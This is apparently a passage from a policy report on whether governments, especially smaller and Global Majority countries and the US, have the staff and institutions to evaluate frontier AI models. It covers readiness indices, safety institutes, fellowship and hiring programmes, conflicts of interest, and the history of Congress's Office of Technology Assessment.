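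Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, compare 40 countries on 43 indicators, which cover AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and effectiveness. A country gets credit for having an AI governance body whether the body employs three people or 300. It gets 100 points if its AI strategy mentions training or skills, and none if it doesn't. Governance bodies are one of seven equally weighted dimensions in one of four equally weighted pillars, and the training question is one of four indicators in another of those seven. Before statistical adjustments, their shares of the total score are:

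Having a governance body: 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28, or about 3.6%

Mentioning training: 1/4 × 1/7 × 1/4 = 1/112, or about 0.9%

Many of the scores are also relative. Zeng and colleagues convert a raw figure x into

50 + 25 × (x − μ)/σ

where μ is the average across countries and σ measures how widely they differ. If the average country had two people who could test a model and one country had six, the formula could give that country an excellent score even if the job needed thirty.

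The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how ready economies are to adopt AI. It covers 174 countries with data from 2023 and averages four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Its skills data include years of schooling, science graduates and basic computer skills. The index also includes fixed telephone lines and postal reliability, which makes sense for a measure of economic readiness. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries.

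The latest Oxford Insights results show wide gaps between regions.

| Region | Average score | Highest-ranked country | Its world rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 81.51 | United States | 1 |
| Western Europe | 64.42 | France | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 54.31 | Estonia | 21 |
| East Asia | 50.32 | South Korea | 5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 45.51 | Saudi Arabia | 15 |
| South and Central Asia | 42.08 | India | 27 |
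| Latin America and the Caribbean | 35.20 | Brazil | 22 |
| Pacific | 31.05 | Australia | 9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 29.12 | South Africa | 65 |

Some of these averages combine very different scores. Australia scored 73.11 and New Zealand 61.23. If the Pacific region contains 14 countries, the other 12 averaged only about 25. Small differences in rank are also unreliable. Iida and colleagues rank Canada twelfth, three places below Australia, even though Canada's score of 74.66 is higher, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

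Scores also vary with income in the other indices. On the IMF's scale from 0 to 1, advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 (Vota, 2026, *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*). In the AGILE Index, high-income countries average 58 for governance instruments and middle-income countries 38. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on effectiveness (46 against 43), partly because their public is more accepting of AI.

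The indices often disagree about individual countries. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven of them and found an average correlation of 0.33, so one index typically explains about a tenth of the variation in another. The average was 0.47 for the five older indices. The peer-reviewed version (2026) reports the same range. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart. Differences in coverage and dates explain part of the disagreement, but Levy Yeyati also warns that governments may "invest for the index". A government could improve its AGILE score by naming an AI authority, even if it never hired staff for it.

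### Why digital government is a poor guide

Estonia is known for its online public services, and the people who run them know a great deal about databases, digital identity and keeping systems running. Questioning an AI developer's test results, however, takes experience running such tests. A good security engineer could gain that experience fairly quickly, but a country's score for online services doesn't show whether anyone in its government has.

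An index can also underrate a country that has slow online services but employs ten excellent evaluators in a university laboratory. More useful indicators would be the number of public employees who have run an evaluation, the models they can test before release, and the time they take to publish an assessment. Governments could report all three without revealing dangerous details.

Institutions that look strong on paper may offer little protection in practice. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, describe a household in Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. A domestic worker there may not know that a smart camera is sending video to a phone she has never seen, or where she could complain. Their evidence concerns smart homes and cybersecurity assessments, so it has little bearing on frontier AI. But the AGILE Index,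 like those assessments, scores institutions without checking whether people can use them.

### Four different gaps

Researchers use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically and socially disadvantaged. Albayaydh and Flechais distinguish four gaps in these countries: computing infrastructure and access, technical talent, participation in international forums, and institutions that can enforce international norms at home. They credit this division to Kumar's *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, but Kumar lists public AI literacy and policymakers' understanding of AI instead of forums and enforcement. Kumar considers policymakers' understanding the most important of the four because governments need it to close the other gaps.

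*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. However, overseeing AI takes much less computing power than building it. A ministry can test a released model through an ordinary paid account, and many such tests would cost less than one engineer's salary. Early access is much harder to get. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only one government body outside the US, AISI.

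Some African AI laws and strategies seem to have been drafted without technical experts. The AI strategies of thirteen governments in Sub-Saharan Africa promise to monitor risks, but Iida and colleagues found a detailed method in only four. Okolo and Raji criticise a Nigerian bill for requiring risk assessments without distinguishing levels of risk or including adequate technical specifications. A shortage of experts could explain both findings, but so could haste or a decision to leave the details to later regulation.

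Seats in international forums have become easier to get, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country. But a seat is less useful to a delegation that has nobody to advise it, because delegates need the same quick technical briefings that legislators need before a vote. Getting a seat may therefore make a small country's lack of staff more obvious.

Enforcement is a separate problem, and hiring an engineer would not always fix it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, finds that many countries with the political will to govern AI still lack the skills, institutions, infrastructure and money. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would license AI and robotics work, but critics cited by Okolo and Raji object that it has no effective way to enforce its rules.

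### What some governments have built

Wealthy middle powers have created small institutes, often outside the ordinary civil service. Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. That is about US$7 million a year, less than the American centre's $10 million, and some of it pays for outside research. If each person cost as much as IFP estimated for the American centre, the full US$7 million would support about 15 people, though Canadian salaries are lower. Canada has no general AI law for the institute to help enforce, because the government's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

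South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government placed its safety institute in a state electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Singapore put its safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, in a centre that had already received S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology. A university can usually pay and promote researchers more flexibly than a ministry can. But if the staff are not civil servants, the government still needs someone inside it to commission their work and act on the results.

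India has far more engineers than Canada or Singapore, and has spent heavily on infrastructure. Iida and colleagues report almost $1.3 billion of federal investment over five years and 38,000 graphics processors, nearly four times the original target. In January 2025, the government announced a safety institute that would spread its research across universities and other partners. It has also committed to an AI Governance Group supported by a committee of technical and policy experts. These arrangements may be a cheap way to use existing talent, but part-time experts would have the same limits as the EU's Scientific Panel.

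In October 2025, Brazil's data protection authority chose three companies to test AI products in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. Officials can study three products closely, so the sandbox could also train the people who will later inspect AI systems. That depends on who attends the tests and whether they stay at the authority.

A single score can be misleading. Kenya ranks 68th overall in the Oxford Insights index but 18th for resilience, which covers how governments prepare for AI's risks. It is also the only Sub-Saharan African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Neither the rankings nor the membership establishes how skilled Kenya's evaluators are, or whether it has a permanent team of them.

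Published budgets also need careful reading. Ethiopia set aside 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) for AI, close to what Canada spends on its institute in a year. But the Ethiopian money is for AI investment in general, and Ethiopia's AI institute is exploring uses in farming, healthcare and justice, so very little of the money may go to people who check other organisations' models.

### Trained people who leave

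Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top AI researchers work abroad. That figure is global, so it may be much too low for a small country with few research jobs. Iida and colleagues describe emigration of AI talent as a problem in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where losing a few people can matter a lot. For example, if a country has eight people who can run an evaluation and five leave, a regulator that needs three has to hire everyone who remains.

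Emigrants go to foreign governments as well as companies and universities. The UK's AISI can offer technical jobs to people of almost any nationality, which helps the UK but may deprive India or Kenya of an experienced tester. Local companies also compete for staff. Kenyan start-ups raised $638 million in 2024, nearly 29% of the African total. A government that pays for more doctorates without creating suitable jobs may mostly be training staff for other employers.

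Several governments are trying to attract people from abroad. China has introduced a visa for technology workers, and Türkiye has one for digital and AI specialists. Poorer countries will find it hard to compete on salary, but they could ask emigrants to advise for a few weeks a year or return to work for a limited period. An emigrant who tests models in London, for example, could help colleagues in Nairobi design a test without moving back, though this would not replace a permanent team.

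### Joint tests, courses and regional centres

The international network of AI safety institutes has produced the most concrete results so far. In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, then compared human and AI judgements of the answers. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied by language and type of harm. Testing only in English could have missed both problems.

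Kenya's participation shows that a country can contribute something useful without a frontier developer or a large budget. However, Kenya contributed to shared methods, which is different from gaining early access to the most capable models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends multilingual evaluation as a technical project that countries can pursue even when relations between them are bad.

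Training is cheaper, but its effect is harder to judge. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, trains civil servants in its region, and the United Nations University has offered an online course for officials from developing countries. A short course can probably teach officials to read critically, but it is unlikely to teach a generalist how to build a test. Organisers could measure what officials learned by asking them to find gaps in a safety report before the course and again several months later.

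National training targets can be even less informative. Uzbekistan's president wants to train five million "AI experts" by 2030, roughly one in seven of the country's people. At that scale, "expert" must mean something closer to a competent user. Basic skills are still worth teaching, since only about a quarter of urban residents in Asia and the Pacific can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. But programmes that teach basic skills do little to staff an AI regulator in the next few years.

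Regional centres could give small countries a permanent team that none could afford alone. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, calling for African institutions to share resources and evidence. In the Pacific, eight financial regulators already cooperate on sandboxes for new financial products, and Iida and colleagues suggest extending that cooperation to AI. These regional efforts are still mostly plans. The United Nations has proposed voluntary ways to pay for a minimum level of AI capacity in different regions, but describes progress as uneven despite many funding announcements.

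The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members review evidence for all governments. Its first report found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with the technology (Moon, 2026, *UN Report Says Policymakers Are Struggling To Keep Up*). The panel can save small countries from reading thousands of papers. But it does not test new models, and an annual assessment will often arrive too late to help a regulator decide what to do about one.

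### Does every country need its own evaluators?

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes shared scientific capacity and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The case for sharing is strongest for tests whose results hardly depend on where they are run. A model that can break into a simulated company network in London can probably do so in Nairobi, so it makes little sense for 190 governments to each build the same simulation.

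If a full evaluation takes five people eight weeks, as assumed earlier, testing 30 models a year requires about 27 full-time staff. If another institute did those tests, and two Kenyan officials spent one week on each model checking the results and adding local tests, Kenya would need the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. Kenya could also start sooner, since hiring two people is usually quicker than creating a laboratory.

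A government that relied on the American centre would learn little about American models, because the centre's news page names only Chinese ones. It could also do nothing if Washington decided to publish less. Findings from a single country may also seem biased when they concern a rival's products. Joint tests by several institutes reduce this problem, provided that members outside the major powers see the transcripts as well as the summary.

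A country with its own evaluators could examine released models for problems that foreign testers have no particular reason to look for, although developers could still refuse it access before release. For example, African mobile money services processed more than $1.68 trillion in 2024, so a model that helped criminals imitate a payment provider's messages in Kiswahili could do serious damage in Kenya while attracting little attention in London. The African Union's AI strategy also emphasizes environmental harm and the loss of indigenous knowledge, neither of which a hacking test would reveal.

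Testing a model in a local language can take little staff time. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts in English and 10% in Kiswahili. With 500 prompts in each language, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A reviewer who can judge 30 answers an hour would need about 17 hours for the Kiswahili set, and a second reviewer could repeat the work to catch mistakes. Writing good prompts would take longer, but a university or civil society group could help and reuse many of the prompts for the next model.

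For most smaller countries, the sensible minimum is therefore a few permanent staff who can question foreign test results and run local tests, while a regional or international team does the expensive work. Larger countries such as India and Brazil have stronger reasons to build full teams, because they have more languages or users to protect and more influence when they ask a developer for access. Even the smallest team needs secure jobs and someone in government who will act on its findings, or its members may soon leave to test models for another employer.

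## Results of fellowships and hiring programmes

A government that can't match an AI company's salary for a whole career may still be able to bring in an engineer for a year or two. Fellowships, staff loans and special hiring drives all rest on this idea, and the US has run enough of them to provide useful evidence. Agencies had much less trouble attracting applicants than getting them through the hiring process and keeping them.

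### How technologists enter government

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externally funded fellowship | Usually a non-profit, with donors' money | The host office | The fellow looks for a job in or outside government |
| Government-run tour of duty | The government | The host agency | A permanent post or a return to the private sector |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | The lender, the agency or both | The agency | The person goes back to the lender |
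| Direct hiring | The agency | The agency | Permanent staff stay; temporary staff leave when their term ends |

TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in congressional offices, gives its fellows three weeks of training in how Congress works before they start. Senior fellows serve for a year and can stay on for a month while they look for a job, according to America's Future (2026). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar scheme since 1973, mostly for people with doctorates. Scientific societies pay for many of its congressional fellows, while federal agencies pay for the fellows they host. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, specialises in AI and other emerging technologies, and places fellows in agencies and think tanks as well as in Congress.

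The government also runs its own fixed-term placements. Presidential Innovation Fellows are experienced technologists who advise an agency for a year or two. The US Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years and aims to move them into permanent federal jobs. The Corps's parent agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), formally employs them and lends them to other agencies. In Tech Force, the largest scheme, each agency hires and pays its own recruits.

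The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state governments and approved non-profits lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, which the agency can extend to four. The employee can stay on the lender's payroll, with the agency refunding all, some or none of the cost, so a professor may be able to keep a salary above the federal pay ceiling. This makes the law a good way to borrow academics, but companies such as OpenAI cannot use it to lend their engineers.

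Direct hiring is probably the most important route, because it can create permanent posts. After President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the federal personnel office (OPM) let agencies use faster direct hiring for AI jobs in six occupations. It also let them appoint temporary staff for up to four years. Agencies used the faster procedure for about 30% of the AI vacancies that followed, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

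Britain and the EU use some of the same routes. British research councils pay for some academics to work in government departments, and for doctoral students to spend about three months with Parliament's science office. In 2025 Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, $1 million to bring AI engineers into government for a year. The European Commission takes on seconded national experts, usually civil servants, whose home employers keep paying their salaries while the Commission adds a living allowance. This avoids the Commission's pay grades, but when an expert comes from a national AI authority, that authority loses an inspector.

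### Policy advisers and software builders

Most people in the largest American programmes build software for the government and have little to do with overseeing AI companies. Digital Corps fellows who finished in 2026 had modernised a medical research archive, redesigned the website of a cloud security scheme and built a public dashboard on organ transplants. According to the GSA, the 2026 Presidential Innovation Fellows' projects include tools for construction permits and rules for reporting cyberattacks. One of their ten host agencies is NIST, the parent of the American AI testing centre, so at least one fellow could be close to frontier AI.

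Tech Force lists AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services among its projects, but not frontier model testing. In its analysis *US Tech Force*, the Institute for Law & AI thinks such testing would fit the programme and might attract better applicants.

The programmes that concentrate on policy are much smaller. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists 15 people placed in 2026, who advise on cybersecurity, privacy, export controls and energy as well as AI. TechCongress had placed 14 the year before and was aiming for 20. A lack of money, willing offices or good applicants could explain the shortfall.

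Other fellowships prepare people for policy jobs without placing them in government. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers three months of supervised research in Washington. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former Intel engineer who studied the internal workings of language models, and a Marine Corps pilot who had used AI agents to speed up military paperwork. People like these could be useful to a regulator, but only if it has a vacancy when their fellowships end.

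Official counts of "AI hires" cover many kinds of job. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's definition included lawyers, product managers and recruiters as well as computer scientists. The Defense Department planned to hire over 9,000 people under this definition by the 2025 financial year, but presumably very few of those jobs would have involved questioning developers about safety tests.

### The latest cohorts

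| Programme | Main work | Applicants | People placed | Pay or cost per year | Share staying in public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2026 | Policy advice | – | 15 | $78,000 or $100,600 stipend (2027 rates) | – |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2026 | Mostly software and technical advice | – | 17 | $163,964 salary (2024); about $380,000 in total | Over 50% of alumni since 2012 |
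| US Digital Corps, finishing in 2026 | Software | – | 71 | $86,000 starting salary | 87% |
| Tech Force, first cohort | Software | Over 35,000 expressed interest | About 500 | $150,000 to $200,000 salary | Too early to know |
| AI Talent Surge, 2023 to 2024 | Mixed | Thousands | About 250 | Varied by agency | About 10% by April 2025, by one estimate |

The total cost of a Presidential Innovation Fellow, according to a form for host agencies, is more than twice the salary listed in the programme's *Common questions*. An office with a $10 million budget, like the American testing centre's, would spend nearly 4% of it on one fellow.

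The two retention figures are defined differently. The 87% in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) refers to fellows who finished and were continuing in full-time government jobs. It excludes anyone who quit early, though probably few did, because LawAI puts the 2024 intake at 70. The figure in *Presidential Innovation Fellow alumni continue their careers within the federal government* (Presidential Innovation Fellows, 2025) covers people who "continue in or return to" government, so it would include someone who left in 2015 and came back in 2023.

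The Digital Corps result is still impressive because about 62 of its 71 graduates stayed while the government was shedding technical staff. But as of May 2026, the programme had not taken in a new class since President Trump returned to office, so there may be no further graduates for now.

### The AI Talent Surge and the end of 18F

Biden's order of October 2023 began the National AI Talent Surge, a drive to recruit AI specialists across the government. In the two weeks after the order, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles. They planned to take 86 fellows in 2024, or about one for every 29 of those applications. The US Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists, drew 507 applicants with AI skills and expected to hire eight more AI specialists by May.

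Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told Axios (2024) that the government had been "flooded with applications of really high-quality people" who knew they would earn less. Buchanan was defending the administration's record, but the application numbers support his claim. They are also consistent with the complaint at the Georgetown round table that slow hiring loses more candidates than low pay does.

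According to OPM (2024), the surge brought in over 250 "AI practitioners" in a year. Agencies planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 and said they currently needed at least 350 more. The plan for 500 covered the following year, most of which fell under a different president, so the 250 hires do not show that agencies missed half their target.

The Trump administration got rid of most of the AI experts recruited under Biden, according to interviews with former officials in Bennett (2025), *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to hire about 250 of them, estimated that about 10%, or about 25 people, remained in April 2025. Many of those who left were still on probation or had fixed-term contracts, like many of the staff at the American testing centre.

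Quirarte's estimate deserves some caution, because it comes from one former recruiter who had resigned after 23 days under the new administration. It is also hard to reconcile with the Digital Corps figures. The task force had planned to bring in 52 Digital Corps fellows for AI-related work by August 2024 as part of the surge, and almost all of that intake seems to have finished the programme two years later. If most of the 52 joined and were among Quirarte's 250, well over 10% of the 250 must have remained. Quirarte may have counted only people whom agencies hired directly. OPM could settle this by checking its personnel records.

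Either way, the episode shows that a drive that hires 250 people in one year leaves most of them on probation, and so exposed to dismissal, at the same time. Probation generally lasts one or two years, according to GAO's *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules* (2026). An agency that recruits steadily always has some experienced specialists who have completed it.

In March 2025 the administration also closed 18F, a team within the GSA that built digital services for other agencies. Its best-known work was on Direct File, a free way to file tax returns online. 18F did not oversee AI companies, so the loss to AI governance was indirect. An agency gets worse at buying software when it loses people who understand it, and 18F's staff could also have learned to assess AI developers' claims about their models.

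By May 2026 the government as a whole had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The administration emphasised that most departures across the workforce were not layoffs. Many former employees disputed this, telling Defense One (2026) that they had left because of a toxic workplace or the threat of dismissal.

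### Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Tech Force to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, wanted the first cohort at work by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025).

| Date in 2026 | Progress | People at work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Over 700 candidates on lists for agencies | – |
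| Late May | About 200 hired | 10 |
| June | – | About 60 |
| 17 November | – | About 500 |

The November figure comes from Kupor, as reported in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The programme added about 20 people a week between late May and mid-November. At that rate, it would reach 1,000 in May 2027, more than a year late and a year before the first fellows' terms end.

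There was no general lack of candidates. The early expressions of interest, about 35,000, came to 70 for each person at work in November, and the housing department's chief information officer said he would take 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could. Kupor blamed a "heavyweight process" in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Personnel officers were unsure which hiring rules applied and were not used to choosing from a central list, and background checks took time. Another official complained publicly about veterans' preference in federal hiring and was then temporarily on administrative leave.

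OPM tests and screens candidates, but each agency has to find the money and complete the hiring. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, a general scheme for graduates that the government discontinued in 2025, had a similar design. LawAI found that about half of the programme's finalists over its last ten years never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which may have put them off, and some finalists probably got tired of waiting. LawAI recommends a dedicated budget and a matching system like the one that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals.

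Tech Force shows that the government can pay a young engineer over $150,000 when it wants to, despite the common excuse that it can't. Recruits start at GS-14, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and one fellow who joined in May had graduated from college only the year before. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the experience usual at that grade, and wondered how their new colleagues would feel. At full size, Tech Force salaries would cost $150 million to $200 million a year, at least 15 times what Congress gives the American testing centre.

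The Digital Corps looks like better value for building up permanent staff. Two years of its starting salary cost $172,000, or about $198,000 for each graduate who stays, though promotions raise the figure somewhat. Two years of a Tech Force salary cost at least $300,000, so each fellow would cost more even if all of them stayed. But Tech Force does not particularly aim to keep people, and some of its fellows arrive with more experience.

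Short stints also let career officials who dislike a project simply wait for the technologists to leave, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out. LawAI suggests letting fellows who complete the programme move into ordinary federal jobs without competing against the public, and sending some existing staff to companies in exchange.

The government has meanwhile kept expanding this hiring model. The Pentagon has started its own branch (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*), NASA has one too, and Kupor plans others. OPM has also told agencies to make early-career workers at least a third of their external hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). Few of these recruits will be able to test a frontier model when they start, but an AI regulator could later hire from among them.

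### Do the programmes change anything?

Programmes publicise their successes. TechCongress credits its fellows with supporting a bipartisan Senate bill on AI accountability and contributing to a data-sharing law that Congress passed as part of the CHIPS Act. "Contributing" could mean anything from writing the central clause to attending a few meetings. Members of Congress and their permanent staff also worked on these bills, and nobody knows what they would have done without a fellow.

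Retention figures are easier to check, but they don't show how many graduates work in government because of the programme. People who apply for a public service fellowship already want to work in government, and programmes pick the most promising of them. If 60% of Digital Corps graduates would have found a government job anyway, the programme accounts for 27 percentage points of its 87% retention rate. If only 10% would have, it accounts for 77 points. None of these programmes has published a comparison group that would narrow this range.

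A programme could build a comparison group from the applicants it narrowly rejected. If it ranks 40 finalists for 20 places, the people ranked 20th and 21st probably differ very little, except that only one of them becomes a fellow. Researchers could follow people on both sides of the cutoff for five years and record who works in government, in what kind of job, and whether they still work on AI. They could also give everyone a developer's test report with known gaps and count how many each person finds.

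The main difficulty in comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection is the small number of fellows. If 60% of fellows and 40% of these applicants were in government after three years, a study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TechCongress would take more than six years to place that many fellows, and far longer if the study used only those near the cut-off. Pooling several programmes or including past cohorts would provide a larger sample.

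Tech Force is already large enough for a study comparing candidates who were hired with those who were not. OPM gave candidates the same technical assessments, and agencies had hired about 500 people by November. If another 200 on OPM's lists were never hired, the study could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the groups. Researchers could compare people with similar scores, but agencies chose whom to hire, so the groups may still differ in ways the assessments missed. Drawing lots between equally good candidates would be better and would cost almost nothing.

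Applicants who narrowly miss selection may also join another programme. Someone whom TechCongress turns down might join Horizon a month later, and the study would then find little difference between them and a TechCongress fellow, even if both fellowships were excellent. Researchers would have to record which other schemes people joined. They could also study offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one, to see what happens to a committee's work without the extra help.

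### Who influences the fellows?

Externally funded fellows raise suspicion because their donors may care about the laws the fellows work on. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding Horizon fellows in several federal departments and on congressional committees that would help to write AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative future catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought that strict licensing rules could protect the leading companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

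Horizon replied that it did not pursue a policy agenda and that Open Philanthropy had no part in choosing fellows or where they worked. The host office supervises the fellow and can ignore their advice.

These safeguards protect against a donor giving orders but do less against subtler influence. A donor that pays only for AI fellows will probably increase the time an office spends on AI, whoever selects them, and a programme may attract applicants who share its funder's worries even if it never asks about them. An office that takes a fellow because it has no expert of its own is also less likely to notice a slanted briefing. Politico's reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked, but not that this changed any rule, which would be very hard to prove or rule out.

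The concern applies equally to donors with the opposite interests. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Congress. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing them. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, has gone further and placed its own fellows in four congressional offices as Congress works on digital asset laws. It both chooses the fellows and has a clear position on the subject. An independent selection panel and several unrelated funders look like worthwhile safeguards by comparison.

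Tech Force has a more direct conflict of interest, because it also borrows managers from its partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The managers take unpaid leave but remain employees of their companies, and their shares continue to vest, or become theirs in instalments. A manager who received $300,000 of shares in December 2024, vesting quarterly over three years, would gain $100,000 of them during a year in government, on top of a federal salary.

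In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this was legal. The law forbids outside pay for government work, but the office reasoned that these shares rewarded earlier work at the company. The Office of Personnel Management argued that without such a ruling, the government would struggle to recruit almost anyone from the private sector for a limited term.

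Ethics specialists were unconvinced by the DOJ ruling. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in that administration. OPM replied that the ruling would apply mainly to the 100 or more managers it hoped to recruit, not to the young engineers. In May 2026 only about 15 managers were in the recruitment pipeline, so the practical problem was still small.

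The main safeguard is recusal, which OPM asked the lawyers to assume would happen. Recusal is manageable for someone repairing a benefits website but much harder in AI oversight, because there are so few frontier developers. The lawyers also relied on OPM's description of the jobs as separate technology projects, not policymaking positions. The ruling therefore offers little support for borrowing an OpenAI engineer to help write rules for frontier AI, even though an AI regulator might want that kind of expertise most.

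Two campaign groups have requested investigations into related concerns, though neither request is a finding of wrongdoing. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, by the ethics watchdog CREW, concerns Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a trading platform and Tech Force partner. Kupor sold at least $1.7 million worth of the shares. CREW also finds it unclear what limits will apply when fellows return to industry. According to MeriTalk, another group asked the Pentagon's inspector general in 2025 to examine the Army's recruitment of technology executives who had kept their company jobs, including OpenAI's chief product officer.

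A public register of each fellow's funder, employer, host office and recusals would make such disputes easier to judge, because journalists could compare these details with the bills and decisions the fellow worked on. Congress could also end donor funding of fellows in its own offices by paying them itself. Stipends for all 15 of TechCongress's 2026 fellows would total about $1.5 million a year, even at the senior rate.

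## The record of technical advice in legislatures

A legislature that votes on technology every session needs long-term advisers as well as one-year congressional fellows, who can each advise on only a handful of bills. The US Congress had its own agency of long-term advisers for 23 years before closing it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because its members felt outmatched by the president's experts. One senator had complained in the 1960s that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. During the 1972 debate, another member described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Both remarks appear in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service.

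The Office of Technology Assessment explained what a technology could do, what harm it might cause and what the government's options were, without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, and the office also hired many outside contractors.

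Republican leaders promised to abolish OTA when they won control of Congress, and it closed on 29 September 1995. They argued mainly that it duplicated other agencies' work. The Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Critics also called its reports slow, costly, sometimes biased and useful to only a few members. Ordinary members could not request a study, because only committee chairs, the board and the director could start one. Some Democrats had doubts too. In 1979 Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set OTA's budget, said colleagues kept questioning the need for it.

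The complaint about speed would be even more serious for AI. A full assessment could take well over a year, by which time developers would have replaced the models it described. But some technical advice, such as an explanation of how evaluations go wrong or of what a computation threshold misses, could stay useful through several generations of models.

### Did other bodies absorb the work?

The agencies that were supposed to take over from OTA were shrinking. Between 1985 and 2017, Congress cut the Congressional Research Service by 29% and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) by 41%, and the number of House committee employees fell by half, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). Some of these cuts came before OTA closed. GAO began writing technology assessments in 2002 but had finished only 16 by 2019, fewer than one a year.

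In 2019, at Congress's request, the National Academy of Public Administration examined six kinds of scientific support and found gaps in four. Other bodies had therefore absorbed only part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in the 24 years since it closed. The effect on legislation is much harder to establish. *The OTA Legacy* describes OTA's analysis as deeper and more technical than that of its sister agencies, but this is OTA's own account, and we can't observe what Congress would have done over the past three decades if OTA had stayed open.

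GAO's science team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025, more than OTA's staff cap, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In about six years it published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page summaries. It can give advice in as little as 24 hours, which addresses the old complaint that such advice came too slowly.

The GAO team's work on AI bills is closer to what a legislature needs than a long report is. During 2023 and 2024, its experts advised on 17 draft bills, although some dealt with other subjects, such as infectious disease. For six months they helped one committee's staff who were preparing several important AI bills, and they sometimes replied within a day. In 2024 the team gave more than 90 consultations to over a dozen committees and to more than 20 members or their staff. Twenty members are only about 4% of Congress, but committees write most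 of the detail of bills. These figures are GAO's own and do not show whether anyone took the advice.

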